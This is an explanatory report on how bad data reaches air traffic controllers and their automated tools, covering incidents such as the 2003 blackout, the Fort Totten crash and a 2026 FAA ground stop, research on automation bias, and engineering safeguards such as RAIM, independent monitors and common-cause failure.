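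Controllers at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the 2003 blackout started, had no indication that their alarm software had stopped at 14:14. Their screens stayed on, and an alarm list with nothing new on it looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the software has stopped. When the computer running the software failed, the stalled program moved to a backup computer, which also failed. Technicians restarted the computers without checking with the controllers that the alarms were working.

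Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three major power lines that had sagged into trees. Neighbouring operators telephoned to report problems, but the controllers had no alarms to match the calls and were slow to accept that their own grid was in trouble. The calls were an independent source of information, and acting on them earlier might have limited the damage. Automatic equipment eventually stopped the collapse by separating the failing part of the grid from the rest, but about 50 million people lost power.

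On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The collision shows how long a silent failure can last. The railway detected trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal through the rails. A train's wheels and axles divert the signal, so the system treats a section of track as occupied when the signal fails to arrive. This is normally safe, because a broken wire also stops the signal and makes the track look occupied.

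The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that faulty equipment had created a stray signal that looked like the real one. As a result, the section of track appeared empty while a train was standing on it, and the automatic control system allowed the next train to approach at speed.

The fault had begun five days earlier, after a crew replaced a part of the circuit. Trains disappeared from the system when they entered the section and reappeared in the next one. Most were moving fast enough to roll through, so nothing happened until one stopped there. The control centre's computer raised alarms about disappearing trains, but such alarms were so common that staff treated them as routine. The driver of the second train, who was the last protection, braked when the train ahead came into view but was too close to stop.

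Controllers had to notice a missing alarm in Ohio and a missing train in Washington. The UK and Los Angeles failures caused great disruption, but staff knew about them at once and could reduce traffic while the remaining equipment still worked.

### The US ground stop of November 2026

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that overloaded switches and routers had begun providing inconsistent data and that controllers had shut down the affected systems as a precaution, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). Unnamed sources in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) instead blamed a network update, which they said had caused a reboot, a crash and an outage.

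Both accounts can be right, because the sources described a possible cause and Duffy described its effect. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) relays a fuller statement from the FAA, which supports the idea that work on the network triggered the failure. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, had been installing a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and old equipment became unstable. The statement does not mention the reboot and crash that CBS's sources described.

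The bad input was therefore a flood of network messages. No wrong flight plan or aircraft position appears in the official account. The flood disrupted radar feeds and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports. According to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026), Duffy said on the first day that the problem affected all 22.

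It remains unclear what was "inconsistent" about the data. AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation* quotes a similar phrase from the FAA's website, "inconsistencies in the data". If radar feeds were cutting in and out, controllers would have seen the gaps. It would have been more dangerous if two feeds were giving different positions for the same aircraft, because a controller who saw only one of them might have had no reason to doubt it. The FAA describes unstable feeds and lost connections, which suggests interruptions, but it has not explicitly ruled out false positions.

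Several things limited the harm. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to aircraft and follow them. The ground stop kept more aircraft from joining the roughly 3,500 already in the air, all of which landed safely. L3Harris then disconnected El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network became stable again. The FAA also disabled the broadcast function on the routers at those sites and on about 60 similar ones elsewhere.

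The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day and said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) puts cancellations at more than 18,000 but gives no dates for that figure, which may include cancellations on the following days.

According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy said that L3Harris had replaced the router at Amarillo about three weeks earlier, and that the work in El Dorado appeared to have triggered problems at Amarillo. If so, the new router had run for about three weeks without obvious trouble, and the fault appeared only when something changed in El Dorado. Testing each router separately might not have revealed it. The UK engineers had a similar difficulty with the message queue, where the problem was in the interaction between two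 systems that each worked as designed.

L3Harris gave a more specific explanation on 30 November, saying that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The company had asked the router's manufacturer to change its software. It did not name the manufacturer or the two types of router.

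L3Harris did not say why one router caused so much trouble when 68 others of the same model were already running, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). The owner of Juniper Networks, which made the new routers, had said two weeks earlier that its device was "functioning exactly as intended". That could be true even if the routers were incompatible, since each type might work as designed.

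The finding is also provisional. *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told the Washington Post there was no final determination. Most of those explaining the failure stand to gain or lose from the answer. L3Harris did the work under investigation, and Duffy has been asking Congress for billions of dollars to replace the company's network. House and Senate committees scheduled hearings for 1 and 2 December. An independent review like the British one would be more convincing than the statements so far.

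The ground stop began while the FAA was introducing SMART, its new planning tool, and some people suspected a connection. The FAA says there was none, and so does the tool's maker in Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

### What do investigations leave out?

Investigators usually start from visible harm, so their reports are a poor guide to how often controllers catch bad data. Suppose controllers receive bad data 1,000 times in a year. They notice and correct the problem 990 times, and the other ten cases lead to incidents that someone investigates. Every investigated case would then involve an error that controllers missed, although they missed only 1% of all errors.

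The files can also understate how often bad data occurs. The track circuit at Fort Totten was already failing to detect trains during the five days before the collision, but no accident happened in that time. Similarly, a wrong altitude may do no harm if no other aircraft is nearby, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

One or more similar flight plans could have arrived before the 2021 rewrite, because the 2018 version would have sent them to staff and continued running. Staff would have handled them as routine rejections. NATS was therefore too firm when it inferred in its preliminary report that no earlier plan could have had the same characteristics because the main program and its backup had never both failed before. The 15 million plans the program had processed successfully are also weaker evidence of safety, because the version that failed had processed only some of them.

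Organisations record some of the faults that cause no disruption. NATS classified about 91% of its technical events from January to October 2023 as planned and 8.3% as technical incidents. Only two of them, the August failure and a network fault on 14 June, delayed flights. The June fault caused 12,395 minutes of delay. NATS says most of the problems its engineers resolve are invisible even to the people using the systems.

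These figures cover equipment problems that engineers dealt with, not the times a controller saw an implausible altitude, asked the pilot and typed in the right one. Such a correction takes a few seconds and may leave only the corrected number in the records.

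## Do controllers notice when the advice is wrong?

In experiments, researchers can count the errors that investigations leave out, because they decide when the tool fails and can see whether anyone notices. In simulators, a reliable tool helps controllers find conflicts, but they may be worse at finding a conflict the tool misses than they would be with no tool.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons people miss a tool's errors. Automation bias leads them to follow wrong advice. Complacency, which means checking too little because the tool has worked well so far, leads them to overlook a problem when the advice is missing. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compare the two in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, looking at the first failure after a long run of correct advice.

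A single wrong altitude can lead to both automation bias and complacency. A controller shows automation bias by approving a climb without looking at the other aircraft because a planning aid wrongly shows that the climb is clear of traffic. Conflict alert may then give no warning as the aircraft converge, and a controller who has stopped watching for conflicts because the software normally finds them is showing complacency.

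People sometimes follow wrong advice even when they had already reached the right answer. In research on software for medical diagnosis, clinicians changed a correct decision to follow wrong advice in 6% of cases.

A missing warning is usually harder to notice than a false one, because a false warning draws attention. In a simulated control task, 96 people monitoring several automated displays failed to notice missing warnings about 2.5 times as often as false ones. They also caught fewer of the displays' failures when they had more work to do. They caught failures about equally well whether the displays were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time.

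Checking a reliable tool less often can be sensible, even though the word "complacency" makes it sound like a fault. Suppose a tool misses one conflict in 1,000 and a controller deals with ten conflicts a day. The tool will miss one about every 100 working days. A controller who repeats all of the tool's work has less attention for everything else.

### What happened in the simulators?

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in simulated "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots share decisions with controllers. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

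One conflict is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, but it shows that the aid could make controllers miss something they could find without it.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. Imperfect automation made their performance significantly worse. It also made them more confident that they could manage without the tool, so they had apparently noticed that it was unreliable. A tool that missed conflicts seemed to do more harm than one that gave false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

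Rovira and Parasuraman published another experiment with certified controllers in 2010. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the FAA by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, gives its results for two imperfect tools. The first tool missed a third of the conflicts but gave no false alarms, and controllers did about as well with it as with no tool. The second caught every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did about half a standard deviation better with this second tool than with none.

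These results may seem to contradict Metzger and Parasuraman's, but an overall score can rise while performance on the tool's misses falls. Suppose controllers working alone find 80% of conflicts. With a tool, they find 95% of the conflicts it flags but only 50% of those it misses. If the tool flags 90% of conflicts, the controllers find:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

The overall score improved by more than ten points, but the controllers' success rate on conflicts that the tool misses fell from 80% to 50%. A trial that reports only the overall score would not show this drop, which is the figure that matters most when bad data prevents a tool from giving an alert.

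Tools in these experiments also fail far more often than tools in service. Rein and colleagues report that in the FAA's tests of its planning aid on recorded traffic, the software missed so few conflicts completely that engineers counted late alerts as misses instead. The first tool in Rovira and Parasuraman's 2010 study missed one conflict in three. Participants who see several failures in an afternoon learn to expect them, whereas a controller may work for months without seeing one. Laboratory experiments may therefore overestimate how often controllers notice rare failures.

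### Is 70% reliability enough?

In the example above, a tool that flagged only two-thirds of conflicts would leave the overall score at 80%, the same as having no tool. Researchers have looked for a similar break-even point in real experiments. The best-known figure is 70%, from an analysis by Wickens and Dixon in 2007. It uses this definition of reliability:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases

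A hit is a correct warning, and a correct rejection is when the tool correctly gives no warning. The other cases are misses and false alarms.

According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 experiments by whether people did significantly better or worse with an imperfect tool than without it. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Below that point, a tool was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

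Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They used 34 comparisons from 12 experiments, some of them new, and left out seven of the earlier 16, mostly because those lacked a suitable comparison with unaided work. Their fitted line crossed zero, where aided and unaided performance are equal, at 65% reliability. This was close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results.

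The threshold also exists only because two of the 12 experiments found worse performance with a tool. The same research group ran both, using similar tasks in which people flew a simulated aircraft or operated a drone.

No single threshold is likely to suit every task. In the example with the 80% baseline, the break-even point falls from 67% to 40% if controllers find 70% of the tool's misses instead of 50%. A tool also has to be better to help controllers who do well without it. If they could find 90% of conflicts unaided and still found 50% of the tool's misses, the break-even point would rise to 89%.

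The reliability figure can also mislead. One tool in Rein and colleagues' analysis had a reliability of 95% but detected only 40% of the events it was meant to detect. This is possible when events are rare, because most of the tool's correct results are then cases where there was no event and it gave no alert.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether the FAA's planning aid passes the test. Suppose it correctly flags 90 of 100 conflicts and gives 160 false alarms. If engineers ignore correct rejections, which are pairs of aircraft that passed at a safe distance without an alert, its reliability is 90 out of 260, or 35%. If they include 2,000 correct rejections, it is 2,090 out of 2,260, or 92%. In the real data, Rein and colleagues found that the aid's reliability was above their confidence interval when they counted correct rejections generously and below it when they counted none.

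Even a well-established threshold of 70% would not show that controllers can correct a tool's errors when the same bad data reaches their screens. Both analyses accepted only experiments in which people could see all the raw data they needed for the task. The participants also knew that the tool could be wrong. A controller whose screen uses the same false positions as the tool can't see the correct data, and a silent failure gives the controller no particular reason to be suspicious.

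### Do false alarms make controllers ignore true ones?

Even a good test for a rare fault can produce mostly false warnings, and designers worry that controllers will stop responding to them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real operations in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path and how quickly.

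Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to leave true alerts unanswered or respond to them late, and they did not lose separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, so they had presumably found the conflict themselves.

This is better evidence about daily work than a laboratory experiment. But a small effect could have gone undetected, because about 263 of the alerts were true, or about 53 per facility. If controllers failed to respond to 5% of true alerts at one facility and 10% at another, the difference would be only about three alerts.

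The results also may not apply to data faults. A controller can anticipate an alert when the screen shows two aircraft converging. If the screen shows one of them in the wrong place, an alert from a system with better data may be the first sign of danger, and the controller may find it hard to believe. Before the Fort Totten collision, rail staff had begun to treat alarms about disappearing trains as routine. They could not see the trains, which may help explain why false alarms did more harm there.

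Estimates of the false-alarm rate depend on where and how researchers measure it. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were nuisances, compared with 44% near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figures were 91% and 61%. They based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to and when. This method could count a true alert as a nuisance if the controller ignored it, so the estimates cannot show whether frequent nuisance alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones.

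*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a more extreme case. A system covering upper airspace in West Africa produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. The paper warns that controllers may disregard alerts when so many are false, especially if different alarms share a sound. Two true alerts are too few to show whether they do. The controllers also had other tools that worked accurately, including a flight-plan conflict probe, so they had less need to rely on the faulty alert.

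Controllers can have good reasons to dislike false alerts even if they still respond to the true ones. Rein and colleagues report that controllers generally thought the FAA's planning aid gave too many false alerts. The agency was then considering showing the aid's alerts on the main radar screen, and the concern was that they would distract controllers from the traffic.

### When the tool also chooses what to do

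Conflict alert leaves the controller to work out a solution. A tool that recommends a turn or a new altitude takes over more of the work, and its failures tend to have worse effects. Across 18 experiments from aviation and other fields, people generally performed better with more automation while it worked. When it failed and they had to do the task themselves, those who had been using more automation tended to do worse.

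Nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found that people did worse if their tool had been more automated. The difference was greatest between tools that only analysed a situation and tools that also selected an action. This is probably because people who choose their own actions have to keep track of what is happening, and can use that knowledge when the tool stops. However, only three of the 18 experiments used experts, and most of the others used students.

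Researchers call this difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. According to *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, people who have been using automation are less able to work manually after it fails than people who were working manually all along. The main suspected cause is a loss of situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In air traffic control, this understanding includes knowing which aircraft are about to converge and what each pilot is doing.

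A complete breakdown is obvious, but if the tool keeps giving plausible, wrong advice, the controller has to realise that it has failed before they can take over. The out-of-the-loop problem may delay that realisation, because a controller who has not been working out solutions has nothing to compare the advice with.

It is uncertain how much of the research on alerts applies to tools that recommend actions. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* addressed this with 24 participants, because most earlier work on imperfect automation in air traffic control had concerned conflict alerts. More recently, eight controllers with over ten years' experience each took part in a three-day European trial described in Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. They separated traffic first with conflict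 detection alone, then with advice from an AI system trained on real controllers' decisions as well.

Advice that resembles a controller's own decisions may be easier to accept but harder to question. If the screen shows an aircraft in the wrong place, the AI system could recommend the same turn that an experienced controller would choose from that screen. The controller would then agree with the advice because both relied on the same wrong position.

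Small trials also can't show that mistakes are rare. If eight controllers each received one piece of wrong advice and all eight rejected it, controllers might still accept such advice up to 31% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. If all 24 controllers in a larger trial rejected it, the limit would be about 12%. Showing that controllers accept wrong advice less than 1% of the time would take about 300 independent tests with no acceptances.

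Loss of manual skill develops more slowly. An experiment lasting a few hours can measure whether participants have lost track of the traffic, but not how ten years of using a tool affects their skills. If a controller who resolves 20 conflicts per shift begins to accept a tool's solution for 19 of them, they will devise only one solution per shift, and it may be an unusual one that gives little practice for ordinary cases.

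Today's controllers still devise most solutions themselves, so they get this practice every day. New controllers who train with a tool that suggests solutions may never develop the skill. EUROCONTROL's *Impact of Automation on Future Controller Skill Requirements* (2004) proposed a framework for predicting such changes in skill.

Controllers' manual skills matter most when a tool fails in a sector that has taken on extra traffic because of the tool. More manual practice would help, but controllers might also need traffic managers to reduce the flow of aircraft.

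### Does it help to show the tool's confidence?

A tool's overall reliability is a poor guide to whether its latest advice is right. McGuirl and Sarter argue in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* that this partly explains why people trust automation too much or too little. They studied a neural-network aid that helps pilots detect and deal with ice on an aircraft. They propose showing pilots continually updated information about the aid's confidence, so that pilots can decide in each case whether to follow its advice.

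How much a confidence display can help depends on how good the controller's own judgement is. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, 800 based on good data and 200 on poor data. It is right 98% of the time with good data and 58% with poor data, or 90% overall. The controller's own judgement is right 85% of the time in both cases. An accurate display shows high confidence for the 800 recommendations based on good data and low confidence for the other 200.

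| What the controller does | Correct decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always uses their own judgement | 850 |
| Always follows the tool | 900 |
| Follows the tool only when the display shows high confidence | 954 |
| Does the same, but the display wrongly shows high confidence for half of the poor-data cases | 927 |
| Does the same with an accurate display, but their own judgement is right only 50% of the time with poor data | 884 |

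An accurate display reduces the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 46. The entire reduction comes from the 200 poor-data cases, in which the controller's judgement is better than the tool's. If the controller uses the same poor data, as in the last row, the display slightly increases the number of wrong decisions, because it leads the controller to rely on their own judgement when it is even less accurate than the tool's.

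The display can also be wrong. If it showed high confidence in all 200 poor-data cases, a controller who trusted it would get 116 of them right, compared with 170 using their own judgement. Without the display, a cautious controller might have questioned some of the advice, so false confidence can remove that check.

False confidence is a realistic risk with bad data. The uncertainty intervals in Wu and colleagues' capacity forecasts were too narrow even without added faults, and models given the same incomplete traffic data can agree closely on a wrong answer. A display that based its confidence level on that agreement would show high confidence when the controller needed a warning.

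A display can instead show low confidence too often. Suppose a controller receives 30 recommendations an hour and spends 20 seconds checking each one marked as low confidence. Checking six takes two minutes. If satellite interference raises the number to 24, checking them takes eight minutes, and the controller may already have more crews to guide by voice because of the interference.

Designers could give controllers less to read by showing a few levels of alert instead of a constantly changing number. Likelihood alerting, for example, might show a probable conflict differently from a possible one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, which examines imperfect alerts about nearby traffic, calls for more research into the benefits of this approach. The levels would still mislead controllers if the tool based them on false position data.

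Some researchers are also designing tools that provide more or less help depending on traffic and the controller's workload. This could prevent a tool from interrupting at a bad moment. But if the software counts traffic using surveillance data that omits some aircraft, it may classify a busy sector as quiet and provide the wrong amount of help.

Low confidence is most useful when the controller has time to check and something independent to check against. A traffic manager planning tomorrow's flights can telephone an airport about a doubtful forecast. A controller responding to a conflict alert has about three minutes at most. Asking a pilot for an altitude and hearing the answer might take ten seconds, which is practical for one or two aircraft. If a fault casts doubt on the altitudes of all 12 aircraft in a sector, asking every crew would take two minutes, which could be most or all of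 the warning time.

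## Which safeguards stop a data error before it affects safety?

A controller may have only a minute or two to question what is on the screen, so other safeguards have to stop most data errors before they reach it. According to NATS, engineers normally try first to design hazards out, then use development standards to make the remaining ones less likely, and finally give trained staff procedures for whatever still goes wrong.

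### Checks at entry

Errors are usually easiest to stop where the data enters the system. A format check confirms that every required field is present and has the right form, such as an altitude made up of digits. A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates to check whether the message changed on the way. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random corruption in 4.3 billion. But if the sender types the wrong altitude before calculating the checksum, the message still passes.

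A range check rejects impossible values, but it is hard to decide which values are impossible. An upper limit of 45,000 feet would catch many typing errors, but it would also reject correct reports from some business jets and any U-2 at its normal altitude. A rate-of-change check can catch errors within the range. If an aircraft reports 35,000 feet and, 12 seconds later, 25,000 feet, it would have had to descend at 50,000 feet per minute, which no airliner can do. An altitude that is wrong by 300 feet would pass both checks.

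Plausibility checks compare values with one another. The FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation* tells pilots who load a procedure from the aircraft's navigation database to check that the waypoint names match the chart exactly and that the waypoints are in logical places and in the right order. In the UK failure of August 2023, a check on names alone would have accepted either of the two places called DVL, but a check on location or order would have shown that the exit point was on the wrong side of the Atlantic.

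Software can use time stamps to reject old data, but only if the stamps record when the data was measured. If a ground station stamps a position when it arrives, a message that spent five seconds in a queue looks current, although an airliner at 480 knots has moved two-thirds of a nautical mile in that time. The age limit also has to suit how the data is used. A position 10 seconds old has little effect on a forecast of traffic 20 minutes ahead, but it could seriously affect conflict alert near an airport.

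Waypoints, runway positions and airspace boundaries change slowly, so suppliers can check them before use. The American standard for handling this data is DO-200B, and its European equivalent was ED-76A. According to the FAA's *AC 20 153B*, DO-200B brought clearer data-quality requirements, a more consistent way to approve the software tools that produce databases, better guidance on validation and verification, and new security requirements. Verification checks that a value still matches the one originally supplied, while validation checks that it is right for the thing it describes. If a surveyor records the wrong coordinates for a runway, verification will not catch the error, because every later copy matches the original.

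EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment, has since updated Europe's standard to ED-76B, *Standards for Processing Aeronautical Data* (2024). These standards cover data prepared in advance, so they do little to prevent errors in radar returns or newly filed flight plans. They would probably not have prevented the UK failure, because the database entries for both places called DVL were correct.

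### Setting one bad item aside

Quarantine means moving an item that a program cannot process into a separate queue for staff, so that the program can continue with the rest. This is harder when the item crashes the program, so a separate, simpler program can do it instead. The simpler program records each item's identity before passing it to the main program, and deletes the record when the main program has finished. If the main program stops, the remaining record identifies the item it was working on. The simpler program then withholds that item from the backup program and shows staff which flight it concerns and when controllers will need it.

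Frequentis Comsoft, which made the UK program, worried that an amendment might be useless without the original message. Holding later messages about a flight in the same queue as the original would deal with this, because staff would see them together.

NATS objected that its program could not determine whether a fault affected one plan or many. Limiting the size of the quarantine would help. More than 800 plans can arrive in a peak hour, and staff could enter only about 60 by hand, so they could cope only if fewer than about 7.5% were quarantined. The practical limit would be lower, because the same staff also have to enter changes for aircraft already in the air. If failures exceeded the limit, or several plans failed in a row, the fault would probably be in the program, and the program should stop.

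Quarantine does nothing about an item that the program processes normally but gets wrong.

### Do independent sources agree?

Values that pass the entry checks look plausible by themselves, so software needs another measurement to compare them with. Aircraft positions come from three main sources. Secondary radar calculates an aircraft's position from the antenna's direction and the time the transponder takes to reply. ADS-B gives the position the aircraft has calculated for itself. In multilateration, several ground stations receive the same transmission and software compares the arrival times.

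Radio waves travel about 300 metres per microsecond. If an aircraft is 20 kilometres from station A and 50 kilometres from station B, its signal reaches B 100 microseconds after A. If the aircraft broadcasts a false position 30 kilometres from A and 45 kilometres from B, the expected delay for that position is only 50 microseconds. Stations whose clocks agree to within a tenth of a microsecond would easily detect the 50-microsecond discrepancy.

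Two stations are enough to reject the false position in this example. Finding the aircraft's real position takes at least three stations and its altitude, or four stations if the altitude is unknown. EUROCONTROL notes that conflict alert may need multilateration to work well at low altitude over difficult terrain.

Software also has to adjust the positions to the same moment before comparing them. If a radar position is six seconds older than an ADS-B position, the two will differ by 0.8 miles for an aircraft at 480 knots, even if both were exact. That is more than the 0.42-mile alarm limit in the earlier example of a drifting position, so without the adjustment, an aircraft with good data would set off the alarm.

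When two sources disagree, a third can show which one is wrong if its errors have different causes. But multilateration stations may set their clocks by satellite navigation signals, so interference with those signals could disrupt both multilateration and ADS-B. If software used whichever position most sources reported, two bad sources could then override a correct radar.

Altitude is a weakness of all these methods. Secondary radar gets it from the transponder, ADS-B broadcasts it, and multilateration systems usually read it from the same messages. These altitudes normally come from the same pressure-sensing equipment on the aircraft, so the same error will appear in every source. Asking the pilot helps only if the pilot reads the altitude from an instrument with a different sensor. Satellite navigation also gives a height, but the difference between that height and pressure altitude changes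 with the weather, so software would have to correct for this before comparing them.

### How does a satellite receiver check itself?

A satellite navigation receiver can check the signals it receives against one another, a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver needs four satellites to calculate a position because there are four unknowns: three coordinates and the error in its own clock. With only four satellites, some solution always fits the measurements exactly, so a faulty satellite leads to a wrong position with no mismatch to reveal the error.

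With five satellites, one bad signal keeps the measurements from fitting a single position, so the receiver can detect a fault. It cannot tell which satellite is faulty, because removing any one leaves four, and any four will fit some position. With six satellites, the receiver can leave out each in turn and still have five to check. Only the group without the faulty satellite fits, so the receiver excludes that satellite and continues.

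A pressure altimeter can replace one satellite in either case. The FAA warns pilots not to enter a GPS altitude for this purpose, because the large vertical errors in GPS would invalidate the check.

Without RAIM, a pilot could follow a bad signal for a long time, since the FAA says that the satellites' operators may take up to two hours to detect and correct one. ESA, the European Space Agency, puts the probability of a GPS failure at about 1 in 10,000 per hour, while some flight operations require the integrity risk, or the risk of misleading information without a warning, to stay below 1 in 10 million. Monitoring can therefore miss only about one failure in 1,000:

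1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The warning also has to be quick. The ARAIM TSG's *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, which concerns an advanced form of RAIM, requires a warning within six seconds for certain landing approaches. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers about 430 metres in that time.

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite navigation receivers use to check their signals for errors, has two kinds of warning. One means there are too few satellites to run the check, so the position may be right but the receiver cannot confirm it. The other means the signals are inconsistent. Decision-support tools could usefully make the same distinction, because a controller might cautiously use an unchecked position but should not rely on one that other data contradict.

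If pilots expect to lose receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), the FAA requires them to use other approved equipment, take another route, delay departure or cancel. RAIM offers little protection against spoofed signals that agree with one another, so in areas with spoofing, an aircraft's position still needs to be checked against radar or another independent source.

### Work through one blocked recommendation

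Some bad data will pass all these checks, and a tool can also make a bad recommendation from good data. Engineers can therefore put an independent monitor between the tool and the controller. The monitor tests each recommendation against a few fixed rules and blocks any that break them. It can be simple enough to verify thoroughly, even when the tool is so complex that engineers can't test all its possible inputs.

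Suppose aircraft A is flying east at 35,000 feet and aircraft B is flying north at 33,000 feet, both at 480 knots. Their paths cross 40 miles ahead of A. A tool recommends that A descend to 33,000 feet, where the wind is better. The tool uses B's broadcast position, which is 52 miles south of the crossing point. Spoofing has shifted that position, and radar shows B only 44 miles south.

When two aircraft fly at the same speed on paths that cross at right angles, the smallest distance between them is the difference in their distances from the crossing point, divided by √2:

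With the broadcast position: (52 − 40) / √2 ≈ 8.5 miles

With the radar position: (44 − 40) / √2 ≈ 2.8 miles

The tool accepts the descent because its predicted separation of 8.5 miles is well above the 5-mile minimum. The monitor uses only radar, projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and requires 6 miles of separation to allow for measurement errors. It predicts a separation of 2.8 miles and blocks the recommendation before the controller sees it. The screen shows that the tool has no recommendation for A because the position sources for B do not match.

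If A stays at 35,000 feet, it will pass 2,000 feet above B, so blocking the advice leaves both aircraft safe. The software could also switch to a simpler, verified method, such as listing the altitudes where radar shows no traffic. The controller might then choose an altitude that saves less fuel.

Withholding advice is not always safe. If A were already descending towards B's altitude, blocking a bad recommendation would leave the conflict unresolved. The monitor would then need to alert the controller or offer a verified alternative.

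The monitor's data matters more than its sophistication. If it had used the same false position as the tool, it would have calculated 8.5 miles and approved the descent. Its simple straight-line projection can also block good recommendations, for example when B's route turns away before the crossing point.

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor blocks 95% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. Bad advice would then reach the controller about once in every 20,000 recommendations, but the monitor would block about ten good recommendations for each bad one. Losing that much good advice is acceptable when the advice is about saving fuel, but may not be when the controller urgently needs help resolving a conflict.

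### What can still catch the error after the controller acts?

If the controller follows wrong advice, conflict alert may still detect the resulting conflict, especially if it has data that the earlier steps lacked. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes an improved version that uses data from the aircraft on the altitude the crew has selected and how fast the aircraft is turning. The selected altitude can reveal a misheard clearance before the aircraft starts to climb.

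In the earlier example, a pilot heard 34,000 feet instead of 32,000. Software that relied on the controller's entry gave no alert until six seconds before the aircraft came within 800 feet vertically of the traffic at 33,000 feet. If the crew had selected 34,000 feet, the improved software could have detected the conflict 66 seconds before the aircraft came that close, while it was still at 30,000 feet. This works only if the aircraft transmits the selected altitude and the crew is flying to it.

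Conflict alert can also have its own reduced mode, with different settings that EUROCONTROL allows when one or more radars are unavailable. EUROCONTROL also accepts that warnings may come too late when an aircraft manoeuvres suddenly, because the controller must choose an action, give the instruction and hear the read-back before the crew can carry it out.

Airborne collision avoidance works without the ground systems. Equipment on each airliner interrogates nearby transponders and measures distance from the time each reply takes. If a collision seems likely, the equipment instructs the crew to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. Two equipped aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Neither a false satellite position nor a fault in the controller's computer changes the measured distance. But the equipment gets the other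 aircraft's altitude from its transponder, so a wrong altitude could cause errors in both conflict alert and airborne collision avoidance.

Once a pilot reports that the aircraft is following an instruction from its collision-avoidance equipment, international rules forbid the controller to try to change its path. Contradictory instructions led to a collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. The equipment on a Russian airliner instructed its crew to climb, while a controller in Zurich, who did not know this, told them to descend. The crew descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose pilots were following their own equipment's instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

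### Why is duplication not independence?

Several ground safeguards were unavailable at Überlingen. The same maintenance work had disabled Zurich's visual conflict alert and its main telephone system, and the backup line was faulty. Controllers in Karlsruhe had a conflict alert for the two aircraft and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

Failures that share a cause can make two safeguards far less effective than they look. Suppose two channels each fail once in every 10,000 occasions when someone needs them. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together in:

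1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose 5% of the failures have a cause that disables both channels. They then fail together in:

5% × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million

This is 500 times higher. The chance that both channels fail for separate reasons adds almost nothing to it.

A third identical channel would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. If 5% of failures were still shared, making every channel ten times as reliable would reduce the rate to 5 in 10 million. Cutting the shared portion from 5% to 0.5% would have the same effect, so it may be better to spend money on separate data, software and power than on improving two similar channels.

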